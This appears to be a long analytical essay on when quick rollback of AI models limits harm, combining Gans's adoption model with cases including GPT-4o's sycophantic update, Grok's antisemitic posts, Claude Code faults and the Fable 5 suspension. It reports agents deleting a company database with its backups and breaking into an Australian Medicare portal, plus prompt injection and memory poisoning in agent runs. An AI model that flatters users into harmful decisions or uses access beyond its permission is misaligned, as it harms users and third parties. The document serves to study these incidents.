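In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) makes the same objection to Acemoglu and Lensman. He calls learning that comes with time "lab learning", and he doubts that a laboratory can reveal the harms people worry about most. A new social media algorithm may have harmless effects at first and broader effects once everyone has adjusted their behaviour to it. Generative AI may discourage students because it makes assessment harder, but in the longer run it may also give them a personal tutor.

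His model has two periods. AI brings a benefit b in each period if society adopts it fully. With probability μ, AI is harmful and also does damage d in each period of use, where d is larger than b. A benefit or loss in the second period counts for δ times as much as one in the first. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the share of possible uses in which society has adopted it, so it ranges from zero with no adoption to one with full adoption.

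Suppose first that society can give AI up again. Full adoption in the first period then has an expected value of

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The first two terms are the benefit and the expected damage of the trial. The last term is the benefit in the second period, which society receives only if AI has turned out to be safe. If it has turned out to be harmful, society withdraws it and the second period is worth nothing. The total is positive when

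μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

(The January 2024 draft has d − δb in the denominator, which looks like a sign slip, because the draft's own expression for the expected value leads to d + δb. Gans (2025) is the version published in the journal *Economic Policy*.)

With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, full adoption is better than none as long as the probability of harm is below 39%. The minus sign would give 61%, which is too high, because at 50% the trial already loses 0.55 units on average. Without any chance to learn, society should adopt AI only if the probability is below b/d, or 25%. Between 25% and 39%, the case for iterative deployment rests entirely on learning, because the first period makes an expected loss that only the information gained can justify.

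Lab learning removes this reason for early adoption. A planner who thinks the probability of harm is above 25% waits for the laboratory's results. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's paper, concludes that the case for a pause has to rest on learning something during it.

Acemoglu and Lensman do not really dispute this. They write that they assumed for simplicity that learning does not depend on adoption, and that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. In their closing remarks, they accept that early adoption might help society learn, and suggest that future work study experiments in a few sectors.

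OpenAI's pause suggests that Gans is right that use reveals things that tests miss. But a small amount of use by the company's own staff was enough. Under Gans's assumption that the chance of discovery equals the extent of adoption, so little use would have had almost no chance of revealing anything. Fisher and Hanemann stress that the right policy depends on how much information each increment of development produces. Freeman assumed one extreme, in which any development reveals everything, so a tiny trial is as informative as a large one. Under Gans's assumption, the best choice is all or nothing when adoption is reversible.

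Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, model a planner deciding how much of a resource to develop when some information may arrive by itself and more development makes further information more likely. The best choice is then often to develop only part of the resource. The chance to learn from development can even lead the planner to preserve more, because a partial trial can become more attractive than full development.

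Which assumption fits an AI model depends on the fault. A release to a few hundred users will quickly reveal a fault that affects one request in five, but probably not one that affects one person in a million or appears only when a whole school system relies on the model. The case for iterative deployment is strongest for the first kind of fault, because a small release is enough to reveal it and harms few people, even if the harm lasts. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a newspaper-style commentary, Gans (2024) calls for small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

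### Two kinds of irreversibility

Gans also considers the case where society cannot reduce its use of AI. If society adopts AI in half of all possible uses in the first period, it cannot go below half in the second, even if AI proves harmful. Full adoption still reveals whether AI is harmful, but by then society cannot cut back.

With the same numbers, full adoption is now best only if the probability of harm is below about 15%. At 25%, society should start with half adoption. The chance to learn makes a planner who would otherwise have adopted AI fully more careful, while one who would otherwise have refused it may try a little. Acemoglu and Lensman's irreversibility is similar, except that each sector has only some chance of getting stuck. Their example is secondary schools, which might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

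In both papers, "irreversible" means that people cannot stop using the technology, which leaves out stock harm, where they can stop but the damage continues. A company can withdraw an insecure coding assistant in an afternoon, so in Gans's terms the adoption is fully reversible and his formula gives the optimistic 39%. Acemoglu and Lensman's model also omits stock harm, because it multiplies the expected loss from a disaster by the chance of getting stuck with the technology. If every sector could switch back, the product would be zero and the model would give no reason to delay a better technology.

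It is easy to add the missing case to Gans's model. Suppose society withdraws a harmful AI after the first period, but a share s of the first period's damage recurs in the second. The expected value of full adoption becomes

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b − δμsd

and it is better than adopting nothing in either period when

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d(1 + δs) + δb)

If s = 0, all the harm is flow harm and this is Gans's condition. If s = 0.5, the residue has a half-life of one period. In the right-hand column of the table, the model runs forever instead of stopping after two periods, and the same share of the damage recurs in every later period.

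| Share of the damage that recurs (s) | Highest tolerable probability of harm, two periods | Highest tolerable probability of harm, no end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 32% |
| 1 | 22% | 20% |

Over two periods, lasting damage lowers the tolerable probability from 39% to 22%, although society's ability to withdraw the AI is the same in each row. At s = 0.75 the tolerable probability is 25%, the same as for full adoption when society cannot withdraw the AI. Above s = 0.75, a harmful AI that society has withdrawn is worse than one it cannot withdraw, because in Gans's model a society that cannot withdraw the AI keeps its benefits.

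A long time horizon makes a much bigger difference. If all the harm ends with withdrawal, a planner should accept up to a 77% chance of harm, because one bad period can lead to endless good ones. The limit falls to 32% if half of the damage recurs forever, and to 61% if the damage halves each period. Equal amounts of damage one period after withdrawal can therefore justify very different decisions, depending on whether the damage keeps fading.

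These percentages come from invented values of b, d and δ, and the model assumes that one period of full adoption removes all uncertainty. Real trials provide less information, which would lower all the limits, but they are also smaller, so they risk less harm. Regardless of the particular values, the tolerable probability falls as s rises, and Gans's condition is the most generous case.

### Caution has lasting costs too

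A defender of early release can point out that the extension counts lasting damage but not lasting benefits. A withdrawn coding assistant leaves behind working programs as well as insecure ones, and the speedrun contestants kept their better training method.

This correction is fair, but it makes little difference in this example because the damage is four times the benefit, so equal shares do not cancel out. If half of the benefit recurs after withdrawal, along with half of the damage, the tolerable probability over two periods rises from 28% to 30%. If all of both recurs, it rises from 22% to 25%. Lasting benefits could outweigh lasting damage if they faded much more slowly, or if the damage were initially only a little larger than the benefit.

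Knowledge is the most important lasting benefit. In Gans's model, lessons from a system's failures are useful only for that system, whereas OpenAI wants to apply them to every later system too. A lesson that prevents the same failure in ten later models may justify a great deal of lasting harm. But lessons can also become outdated, as OpenAI's experience with models that stopped at a restriction did once it had a model that didn't stop. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. He was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little. When they differ a lot, the lesson from an early failure may no longer apply, even though customers still have the damage it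 caused.

Pollution economists have found a similar balance. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes two opposite mistakes that a society can make while it is still learning. It can emit too much and be left with the pollution, or it can spend too much on control equipment that it turns out not to need. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes an earlier model in which Kolstad included both possibilities and a pollutant that never fades. If the society could recover the costs of control, faster learning meant that it should emit less at first. If it could not recover all of them, faster learning could mean that it should emit either more or less.

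How easily a developer can reverse its caution therefore matters. In a study of climate policy, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, Kolstad found that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility. OpenAI's pause was like the temporary tax, in that the company lost some use of its model and then restored access. Delaying a medical system could do more harm, since patients who die in the meantime do not benefit from a later release. But for most products, a developer can delay a release by a month more easily than it can find everything left behind by a model it released too early.

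Companies also have private incentives to release too soon. Acemoglu and Lensman show that firms adopt a risky technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage it does. Stock harm probably makes this worse, because a company notices angry users while its model is running, but an attack on a customer's insecure program two years later may never appear in its accounts.

### Was the early caution a mistake?

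OpenAI's statement cites the company's handling of its language model GPT-2 as an example of too much caution. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared malicious use. It later released a partial version, and the full one some months after that. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless. OpenAI now attributes the delay to its earlier belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump, and calls the approach "outsized caution" relative to the apparent power of such systems.

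Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, disputes this account. According to Nolan, he says the release was itself iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in steps and shared what it had learned at each one. He also says that none of this depended on expecting a sudden jump. He worries that the new version of the story shifts the burden of proof, so that a company keeps releasing models unless somebody has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

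OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 may have been right even though the model proved harmless. If a model has a 25% chance of being harmful, a developer who holds it back will look foolish three times out of four. Whether the delay was sensible depends on what OpenAI could have known in 2019, how much harm the delay did, and whether the company could have undone a bad release. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, notes that critics wanted OpenAI to publish the whole model at once for anyone to download. That would have removed the third premise, since a developer cannot switch off other people's copies.

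Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for current models, provided that developers take proper precautions and use it partly to find out when to stop. The second condition is strict, because a developer who waits for a failure bad enough to justify stopping can withdraw the model but will still have to deal with any lasting harm it caused.

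## Which failures end when the model is switched off?

Developers can learn from an early failure without much harm if the harm stops when they withdraw the model. This is roughly the case when people use the faulty output once and discard it, nobody acts on it in a way that has lasting effects, no person or system copies it elsewhere, and the developer has a sound earlier version to return to.

Suppose a tourist asks a chatbot to translate a menu and gets a slightly wrong answer. The tourist eats something unexpected and forgets it by the next day. But if the tourist has a nut allergy, one wrong word could do permanent damage, and if the restaurant prints the translation on its menu, every later guest gets the mistake too. The model has the same fault in each case, but the harm left after a rollback depends on what people did with the output.

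When output is discarded, r, the residue created each day in the formula for total harm, stays close to zero. The formula also assumes that flow harm falls to zero after the rollback, which requires a sound earlier version. If the restored version does f′ units of flow harm a day, completing the rollback a day sooner prevents only f − f′ units. The remaining f′ units continue daily until the developer fixes or replaces the older version too.

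### Four days of flattery

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back looks at first like a case of pure flow harm, because its fault was its tone. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users complained right away. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential". OpenAI recognised the fault by Sunday and rolled back the update from Monday 28 April into Tuesday.

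The fault came from training. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and made several other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

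The results of OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs before any user sees a model, generally looked good. But none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch a model measured flattery. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

The trial with real users was misleading. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the trial preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The trial measured whether people liked the model, so flattery improved the results. A larger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Netflix's statistical monitoring has the same limit, because collecting more data won't reveal a fault that improves the metric the company is watching.

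The warning came from people who had talked to the model. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the new version felt off, and employees set up a chat channel to discuss the flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the good metrics than to these impressions. It later called this "the wrong call" and said it would test for flattery before future launches and allow behaviour problems to block them.

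The number of people who used the update is unclear. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the rollback, reports that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week but gives no separate figure for the faulty version. Since GPT-4o was the default model, the update probably reached hundreds of millions of people. Many would have asked for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula, where flattery does little harm.

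The rollback ended the flattering replies, or at least made them milder, but it did not undo any decisions that users had already made because of them. According to OpenAI, the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, so some people may have quit a job or ended a relationship with its encouragement. Nobody seems to have counted such decisions, which would be difficult because someone who resigned that weekend might have resigned anyway. If 300 million people used the update and one in 100,000 took a serious step that they would not otherwise have taken, that would be 3,000 people. The number of users and the rate are both guesses, but a fault that was harmless for almost everyone could still have had lasting effects on thousands of people.

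In a later lawsuit, a Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). If that is true, withdrawing whichever version gave the advice would not have helped him once he had the clot.

### The restored version was flattering too

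After the rollback, Anna Stewart of CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It would discuss the idea as a metaphor, but added that "no evidence supports that any human is an actual deity". This suggests that the restored version was more sensible, although it is only one answer.

There is stronger evidence that the restored version had the same fault in a milder form. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model too sycophantic, in a post quoted in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one of those updates was the late March version, which OpenAI restored. The company could have gone back further, but it did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

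GPT-4o then remained the default for at least 94 days after the rollback, until OpenAI replaced it in August with GPT-5, a less validating model. If the restored version did only 4% as much harm per day as the withdrawn version, it did nearly as much harm in those 94 days as the withdrawn version did in four. The rollback was still right, because on these numbers it stopped 96% of the daily harm. But users were exposed to the fault for more than four months, and the four days count only their exposure to the worst version.

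The milder version was also harder to detect. OpenAI found the April fault quickly because its most vocal users hated it. In March, Altman and other executives had received emails from people who were delighted with ChatGPT and said it understood them in a way no person ever had. A company that relies on complaints will miss a fault if the people it harms like it. At the time, OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

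Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The cases are not limited to the four days of the April update, and journalists can't tell from them how many crises would have happened without a chatbot. Even so, they make it hard to treat flattery as merely annoying. The chatbot affected some people for a few hours and others for weeks or months.

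Plaintiffs in a wrongful-death suit reported in December 2025 trace the fault back further, describing GPT-4o as "deliberately engineered to be emotionally expressive and sycophantic" from its introduction in May 2024 (Fortune, 2025). If they are right, there was no sound version of GPT-4o to return to. Plaintiffs have a reason to call a fault deep and deliberate, and no court has so far made a finding that supports their description. Still, experts told Fortune (2025) just after the rollback that there was no easy fix for sycophancy, and OpenAI's most effective remedy was eventually a new model.

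Another case involves output that a user kept and shared. In *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), an anonymous woman alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o "to never say no" and that the model validated whatever delusion a user presented. Her former boyfriend used it intensively for months, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*. She says he had it write false, clinical-style reports describing her as dangerous, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) outlines these claims. Such reports could keep damaging her reputation no matter which model OpenAI runs.

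Lawsuits against OpenAI were still arriving a year and a half after the rollback. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs brought in a single week of October 2026. These complaints cover much more than flattery, so their number doesn't measure the April update's effects.

### Grok, Claude Code and Fable 5

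Quick withdrawals have become common. Google Earth's AI feature lasted a day in 2026, and Meta's Instagram photo tool lasted a week (Stan, 2026, *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*). Three other cases can be compared with GPT-4o because the companies' own accounts include enough dates.

| Failure | How long it took to notice | Total exposure | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
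| GPT-4o update, 2025 | About 2 days | 4 to 5 days | Users' decisions; a milder form of the fault |
| Grok update, 2025 | Less than 16 hours | 16 hours | Public posts |
| Claude Code, lower reasoning effort, 2026 | Complaints came soon | 34 days | Probably some worse code |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning, 2026 | Over a week to find the cause | 15 days | Probably some worse code |
| Claude Code, length limit, 2026 | Up to 4 days | 4 days | Probably some worse code |
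| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Up to 3 days | 3 days | Disrupted work; a stricter filter |

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed code that feeds Grok its instructions. According to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the change accidentally brought back old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. Grok wrote a series of antisemitic comments, and xAI disabled it 16 hours after the update.

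Grok published its comments on X. If it had written them in private chats, much of the harm might have ended there. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported that xAI was still working to remove the posts that evening. Removing a post from X does not delete the screenshots people have taken of it. The exposure was at most a sixth as long as GPT-4o's, but what remained was easier to see because social networks are designed for copying posts.

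xAI also may not have had a sound version to return to. It said it had removed the old code, which suggests the underlying model was fine. But according to Maginative, Musk wrote days later that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour through the system prompt, and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". If the model was part of the problem, removing the code would have ended the worst behaviour but left part of the cause in place.

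Anthropic took much longer to fix Claude Code because the faults were much harder to notice. Besides the lower reasoning effort and the length limit on replies, Claude Code had a bug that Anthropic introduced on 26 March 2026 and fixed on 10 April. At least one of the three faults was active on about 41 of the 47 days between the first change and the last fix.

The bug was in a feature meant to save time. After a session sat idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear its older reasoning once. Instead, it did so at every later step, so it kept losing the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic says the faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated internal experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce.

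Users had been complaining since early March, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation. Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic compensated subscribers by resetting their usage limits, which replaced the allowance they had wasted on bad answers but did not improve any code they had accepted.

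### What users lose in a withdrawal

Withdrawing a model can leave all its users without it for weeks, as happened with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, after learning of a way around some of its safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says it had to disable the model for all customers. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after 19 days, ending what *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls a standoff with the Trump administration.

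Developers found automated work stopped halfway through, and companies rushed to replace Fable 5 with competing models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In early testing, the payments company Stripe had used the model to overhaul 50 million lines of code in one day, which would have taken its engineers over two months without it. Losing the model for 19 days could be expensive for someone with a similar project. But Anthropic's other models stayed available, and customers had managed with those until three days before the withdrawal.

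How much harm the suspension prevented is disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same software flaws that researchers had found with Fable 5, and the company said it knew of no case that had led to harm. If that is right, f was close to zero and the suspension did more harm than good, though Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion. Even a small chance of a serious attack could have justified a few days offline, because the theft of a database can't be undone, but all 19 days are harder to justify.

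The earlier calculations left out the benefit users lose when a model is withdrawn. If users lose c units of benefit for each day without the new model, withdrawal is worthwhile only when it prevents more than c units of harm a day. A rollback keeps c small because users lose only the difference in benefit between the two versions. If the model is switched off without a substitute, c is the full daily benefit it provided.

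People can also become attached to a model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users said the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI then studied a sample of conversations and found possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users, which would be about 1.2 million people, since the company equated 0.07% with 560,000. That figure is for attachment to ChatGPT in general, and nobody seems to have measured how many of these users grieved for GPT-4o or for how long.

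An older case shows that even a change much smaller than a retirement can upset people who rely on an AI companion. Replika, an app for creating such companions, once ran on OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their companions. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when the app began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies.

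Like other residues, users' attachment builds up while a model runs, but much of the pain comes when the developer withdraws the model. Few people can have grown attached to the April update of GPT-4o in the four days it was available, but GPT-4o as a whole had been in use for about 15 months when GPT-5 replaced it. Withdrawing a model sooner therefore also makes its withdrawal less painful.

Users' attachment to a model can also undo its withdrawal. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. By then, Altman had said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Customers can now choose its personality.

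### Which faults are closest to pure flow?

Outages come closest to ending without lasting harm, because a model that is unavailable gives no bad answers. They do lasting harm mainly when the work cannot wait. The Fable 5 suspension was in effect a 19-day outage. Its known effects were delay and the cost of switching to other models, and the interrupted tasks could presumably resume afterwards.

Over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests, is nearly as close to a pure flow harm. Anthropic's fix for Fable 5 included a stricter filter that blocks more innocent requests during ordinary programming. The system tells the user about the block and sends the request to an older model, so the usual harm is a somewhat weaker answer. If the user wanted help repairing a security flaw, a refusal could leave the flaw open for longer. Anthropic admits that false alarms have become more frequent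 but does not describe what happened to the work they interrupted, so the case for calling this a flow harm rests more on how the system works than on measurement.

Whether the harm from degraded quality ends when the model is switched off depends on whether users notice the decline. A programmer who sees Claude Code forgetting its own plan will stop, complain and try again, and mostly loses time. But no programmer could have recognised the 3% drop from the length limit in a single answer, and people keep work that looks fine. An obvious decline is therefore mostly flow harm, while a subtle one goes undetected for longer and leaves more flawed work behind.

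Failures of tone are the hardest to classify, although they sound the most trivial. Rudeness in a private chat is almost entirely a flow harm. Grok's comments and GPT-4o's flattery were not, because Grok published its comments and the flattery also worked as advice. OpenAI had expected the April update to GPT-4o to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance.

The companies' accounts are much better evidence of how long users were exposed to a fault than of the harm that remained afterwards. They give dates, sometimes to the hour, for when a fault began and ended, but none includes later follow-up with users. OpenAI came closer when it studied conversations after GPT-5 for signs of harm in the users themselves. But those conversations contain only what users chose to tell the chatbot. To find out whether people acted on its flattery, OpenAI would have had to ask them a few weeks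 later.

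## What do agents' actions, AI-written code and copied models leave behind?

Researchers can't easily find out what people did after a chatbot flattered them, but they can inspect files, code and model weights long after the model that produced them is withdrawn. They have begun to test whether anyone can undo an agent's actions, how long faults in AI-written code last, and whether a flaw in one model can pass to the next.

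### Which actions can an agent undo?

An AI agent acts through tools, which are programs that let it do things such as read a file, send a message or change a database. Many tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. An agent's owner decides which tools it may use, but that doesn't determine whether a mistake would be permanent. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of action for judging this.

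| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a database |
| R1, restorable | Putting back exactly what was there | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, that reaches an acceptable equivalent | Creating a database table, which the agent can delete again |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab that holds an unsaved draft |
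| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Sending a message to outsiders |

They suggest that an agent take R0 actions freely and R1 actions if it reports them afterwards. It should ask before R2 actions unless it has an approved budget, ask before every R3 action, and never take R4 actions on its own.

Restoring an earlier state exactly has three requirements. Somebody must have recorded that state in full. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must already be able to restore it without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of every change might meet the first requirement but neither of the others. Once private data has been disclosed, the third can never be met, because deleting the published copy doesn't make its readers forget it.

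Restoring an earlier version of the model meets none of these requirements. In the formula for a single event, L(1 − e^(−λT)), a rollback shortens T, whereas reversibility reduces the loss L. Reversibility does not always make L small, because, as Waghmare and Sufi point out, an action that somebody can compensate for may still do serious harm before the compensation arrives.

Of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, 62.1% were in the lowest class, which only reads data, and 21.5% were in the highest, whose effects are irreversible. Those 115 irreversible tools make up 57% of the 203 that change something. These figures count tools rather than uses, so they don't show what share of the changes agents make are irreversible. Each tool is also classed by its broadest effect, so one that can publish data counts as irreversible even if agents mostly use it for something harmless.

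The labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with AI assistance, and no independent person has rated the tools. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, but for 139 of these, Sufi approved an AI's proposed ratings in batches. Only 75 of the ratings matched the draft labels, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample included all 31 tools with a draft label of restorable, but Sufi rated only two tools restorable. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an effect. If changing a calendar entry automatically notifies a client, the draft label depends only on whether the agent can change the entry back, but a stricter reviewer would count the notification too.

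The exact percentages are therefore unreliable. But most of the review's changes rated tools as less reversible, so the drafts may overstate what an agent can undo.

### Asking before acting

A classification like this is useful if it makes an agent stop and ask at the right moments. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs, all by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted the points at which their rules would have made the agent ask a person for approval. In 949 of the runs, the test's designers had planted an attacker's instructions in material the agent would read. The attack succeeded in 47 of those runs, and the researchers could link the success to a particular action in 29 of them.

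The rules would have required approval for all 29 actions. A simpler rule, requiring approval whenever an agent writes something, would have covered 18. The rules covered the other 11 only because they treat a visit to a web page as a possible leak. An agent can send out private data in the address of a page it fetches, even though fetching looks like reading.

Both rules would have interrupted people often. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the researchers' rules would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times. Of the 770 such runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. People who face that many requests may start approving them without reading them. A replay can't measure that because nobody had to answer the requests.

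### Undoing can destroy later work

An action that is restorable at first may not stay restorable. In one set of tests, Waghmare and Sufi edited a text file as an agent would, had a later writer change a different paragraph, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. In all four versions of the file, this removed both the agent's edit and the later writer's work. A method that compares the saved copy with both later versions removed only the agent's edit, but it left the file unchanged when both edits had changed the same line.

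In Git, which programmers use to keep the history of their code, the researchers undid the latest change after a colleague had added one on top of the agent's. The command removed the colleague's change from the history and left the agent's in place. In a small database, the agent had created a table, and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also deleted the new row. Anyone who checked the repair by comparing the database with its earlier state would have concluded that it had worked.

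The same action can also belong to different classes on different computers. Reopening a closed tab restored an unsaved draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three browsers recovered a draft from an editor with formatting.

These were small tests on artificial files, and the researchers chose cases that seemed likely to reveal problems, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in real companies. They do show that slow detection can make recovery harder, which the single-event formula leaves out because it treats L as fixed. A company that notices a bad edit within an hour can restore yesterday's copy and lose little other work. After a month, restoring that copy would erase a month of other people's work, so someone has to pick out the agent's changes by hand.

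### A deleted database and a breached portal

In April 2026, Jeremy Crane reported that an AI agent had deleted the live database of PocketOS, the car rental software company he founded. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, one command also wiped the backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

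TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that PocketOS's cloud host, Railway, kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data. Railway's system let a single command delete both without asking for confirmation. The error began in a test environment and should have stayed there, but the agent's credentials also worked on the live system.

Railway's first messages suggested that it could not recover the data, so PocketOS started rebuilding what it could by hand. Days later, Railway restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. It also extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before deleting data. By Waghmare and Sufi's definitions, the loss was hard to recover (R3) rather than irreversible (R4), because an earlier state existed but only the host could restore it. PocketOS could not have known that the data was recoverable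 when it started rebuilding.

The breach of an Australian government website did less damage but took much longer to become known. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent broke into the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. and retrieved both public and non-public data.

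| | PocketOS | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging act | 9 seconds | About an hour |
| Until the agent's user or developer knew | A day at most | Up to 54 days |
| Until the owner of the damaged system knew | A day at most | 84 days |
| Known loss | Database and backups, later restored | Internal files and settings exposed |

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's security staff found the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and accepted that it should have responded better.

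Fast withdrawal would not have helped much in either case. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a rollback one minute after it began would have come too late. OpenAI had not released the agent that broke into the Medicare portal. The agent did its damage during internal use, as did the model OpenAI paused in the summer of 2026.

Exposure time also leaves out how long the developer takes to tell the victim, which in the Medicare case was at least another 29 days after OpenAI knew. By OpenAI's account, the agent read parts of the portal's program files, listed others and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted data or kept a way back in. If the agent had kept a way back in, switching it off would not have closed that access, and Services Australia would have had no reason to look for it until September.

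If an attacker plants a false instruction in the memory an agent keeps between sessions, a replacement model that reads the same memory will also receive that instruction.

### How long do faults in AI-written code last?

A fault in a program may do no harm for years, whereas a deletion does its damage at once. Liu and colleagues describe how GitHub Copilot changed a program called hysteria2 so that it ran a command in an unsafe way. The flaw may not have been exploitable at the time, but an attacker could have used it if a later change had let outside input reach the command. A developer removed the unsafe setting before that happened.

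More than a fifth of the flaws that Liu and colleagues followed were still in the latest version of the project. Over half of the flaws were less than three months old, so the overall rate mostly describes young ones. The survival rate was 28.2% for flaws three to six months old and 19.4% for those six to nine months old, but it did not fall steadily with age. The study also counts a flaw as gone if its whole file was deleted, so some flaws may have disappeared without anyone noticing them.

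The assistants fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced, about 440,000 against 433,000, but they introduced roughly three security issues for every two they fixed. Withdrawing an assistant would therefore stop some repairs as well as new faults. On these figures, it would still slow the growth of security problems, but the net reduction would be only about a third of the number of new issues prevented.

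Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tracked lines of code instead of known flaws. They followed about 649,000 lines that people and AI agents had added to 215 open-source projects in 2,794 sets of changes. By the end of 2025, later changes had altered or deleted 34.5% of the lines people had added, 24.1% of those from agents that work under a developer's supervision, such as Copilot, and 38.0% of those from Devin, a more autonomous agent. These percentages give each set of changes equal weight, however many lines it added.

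Among the lines that did change, the median time to change was about 40 days. Most lines did not change during the study, which followed the typical unchanged line for about seven months, so 40 days is not a half-life. If lines changed at a constant rate, the half-life would be roughly a year for human code and a year and a half for code from supervised agents. But many of the changes came early, as with the flaws Liu and colleagues studied, so lines that survive the first months probably last longer than that.

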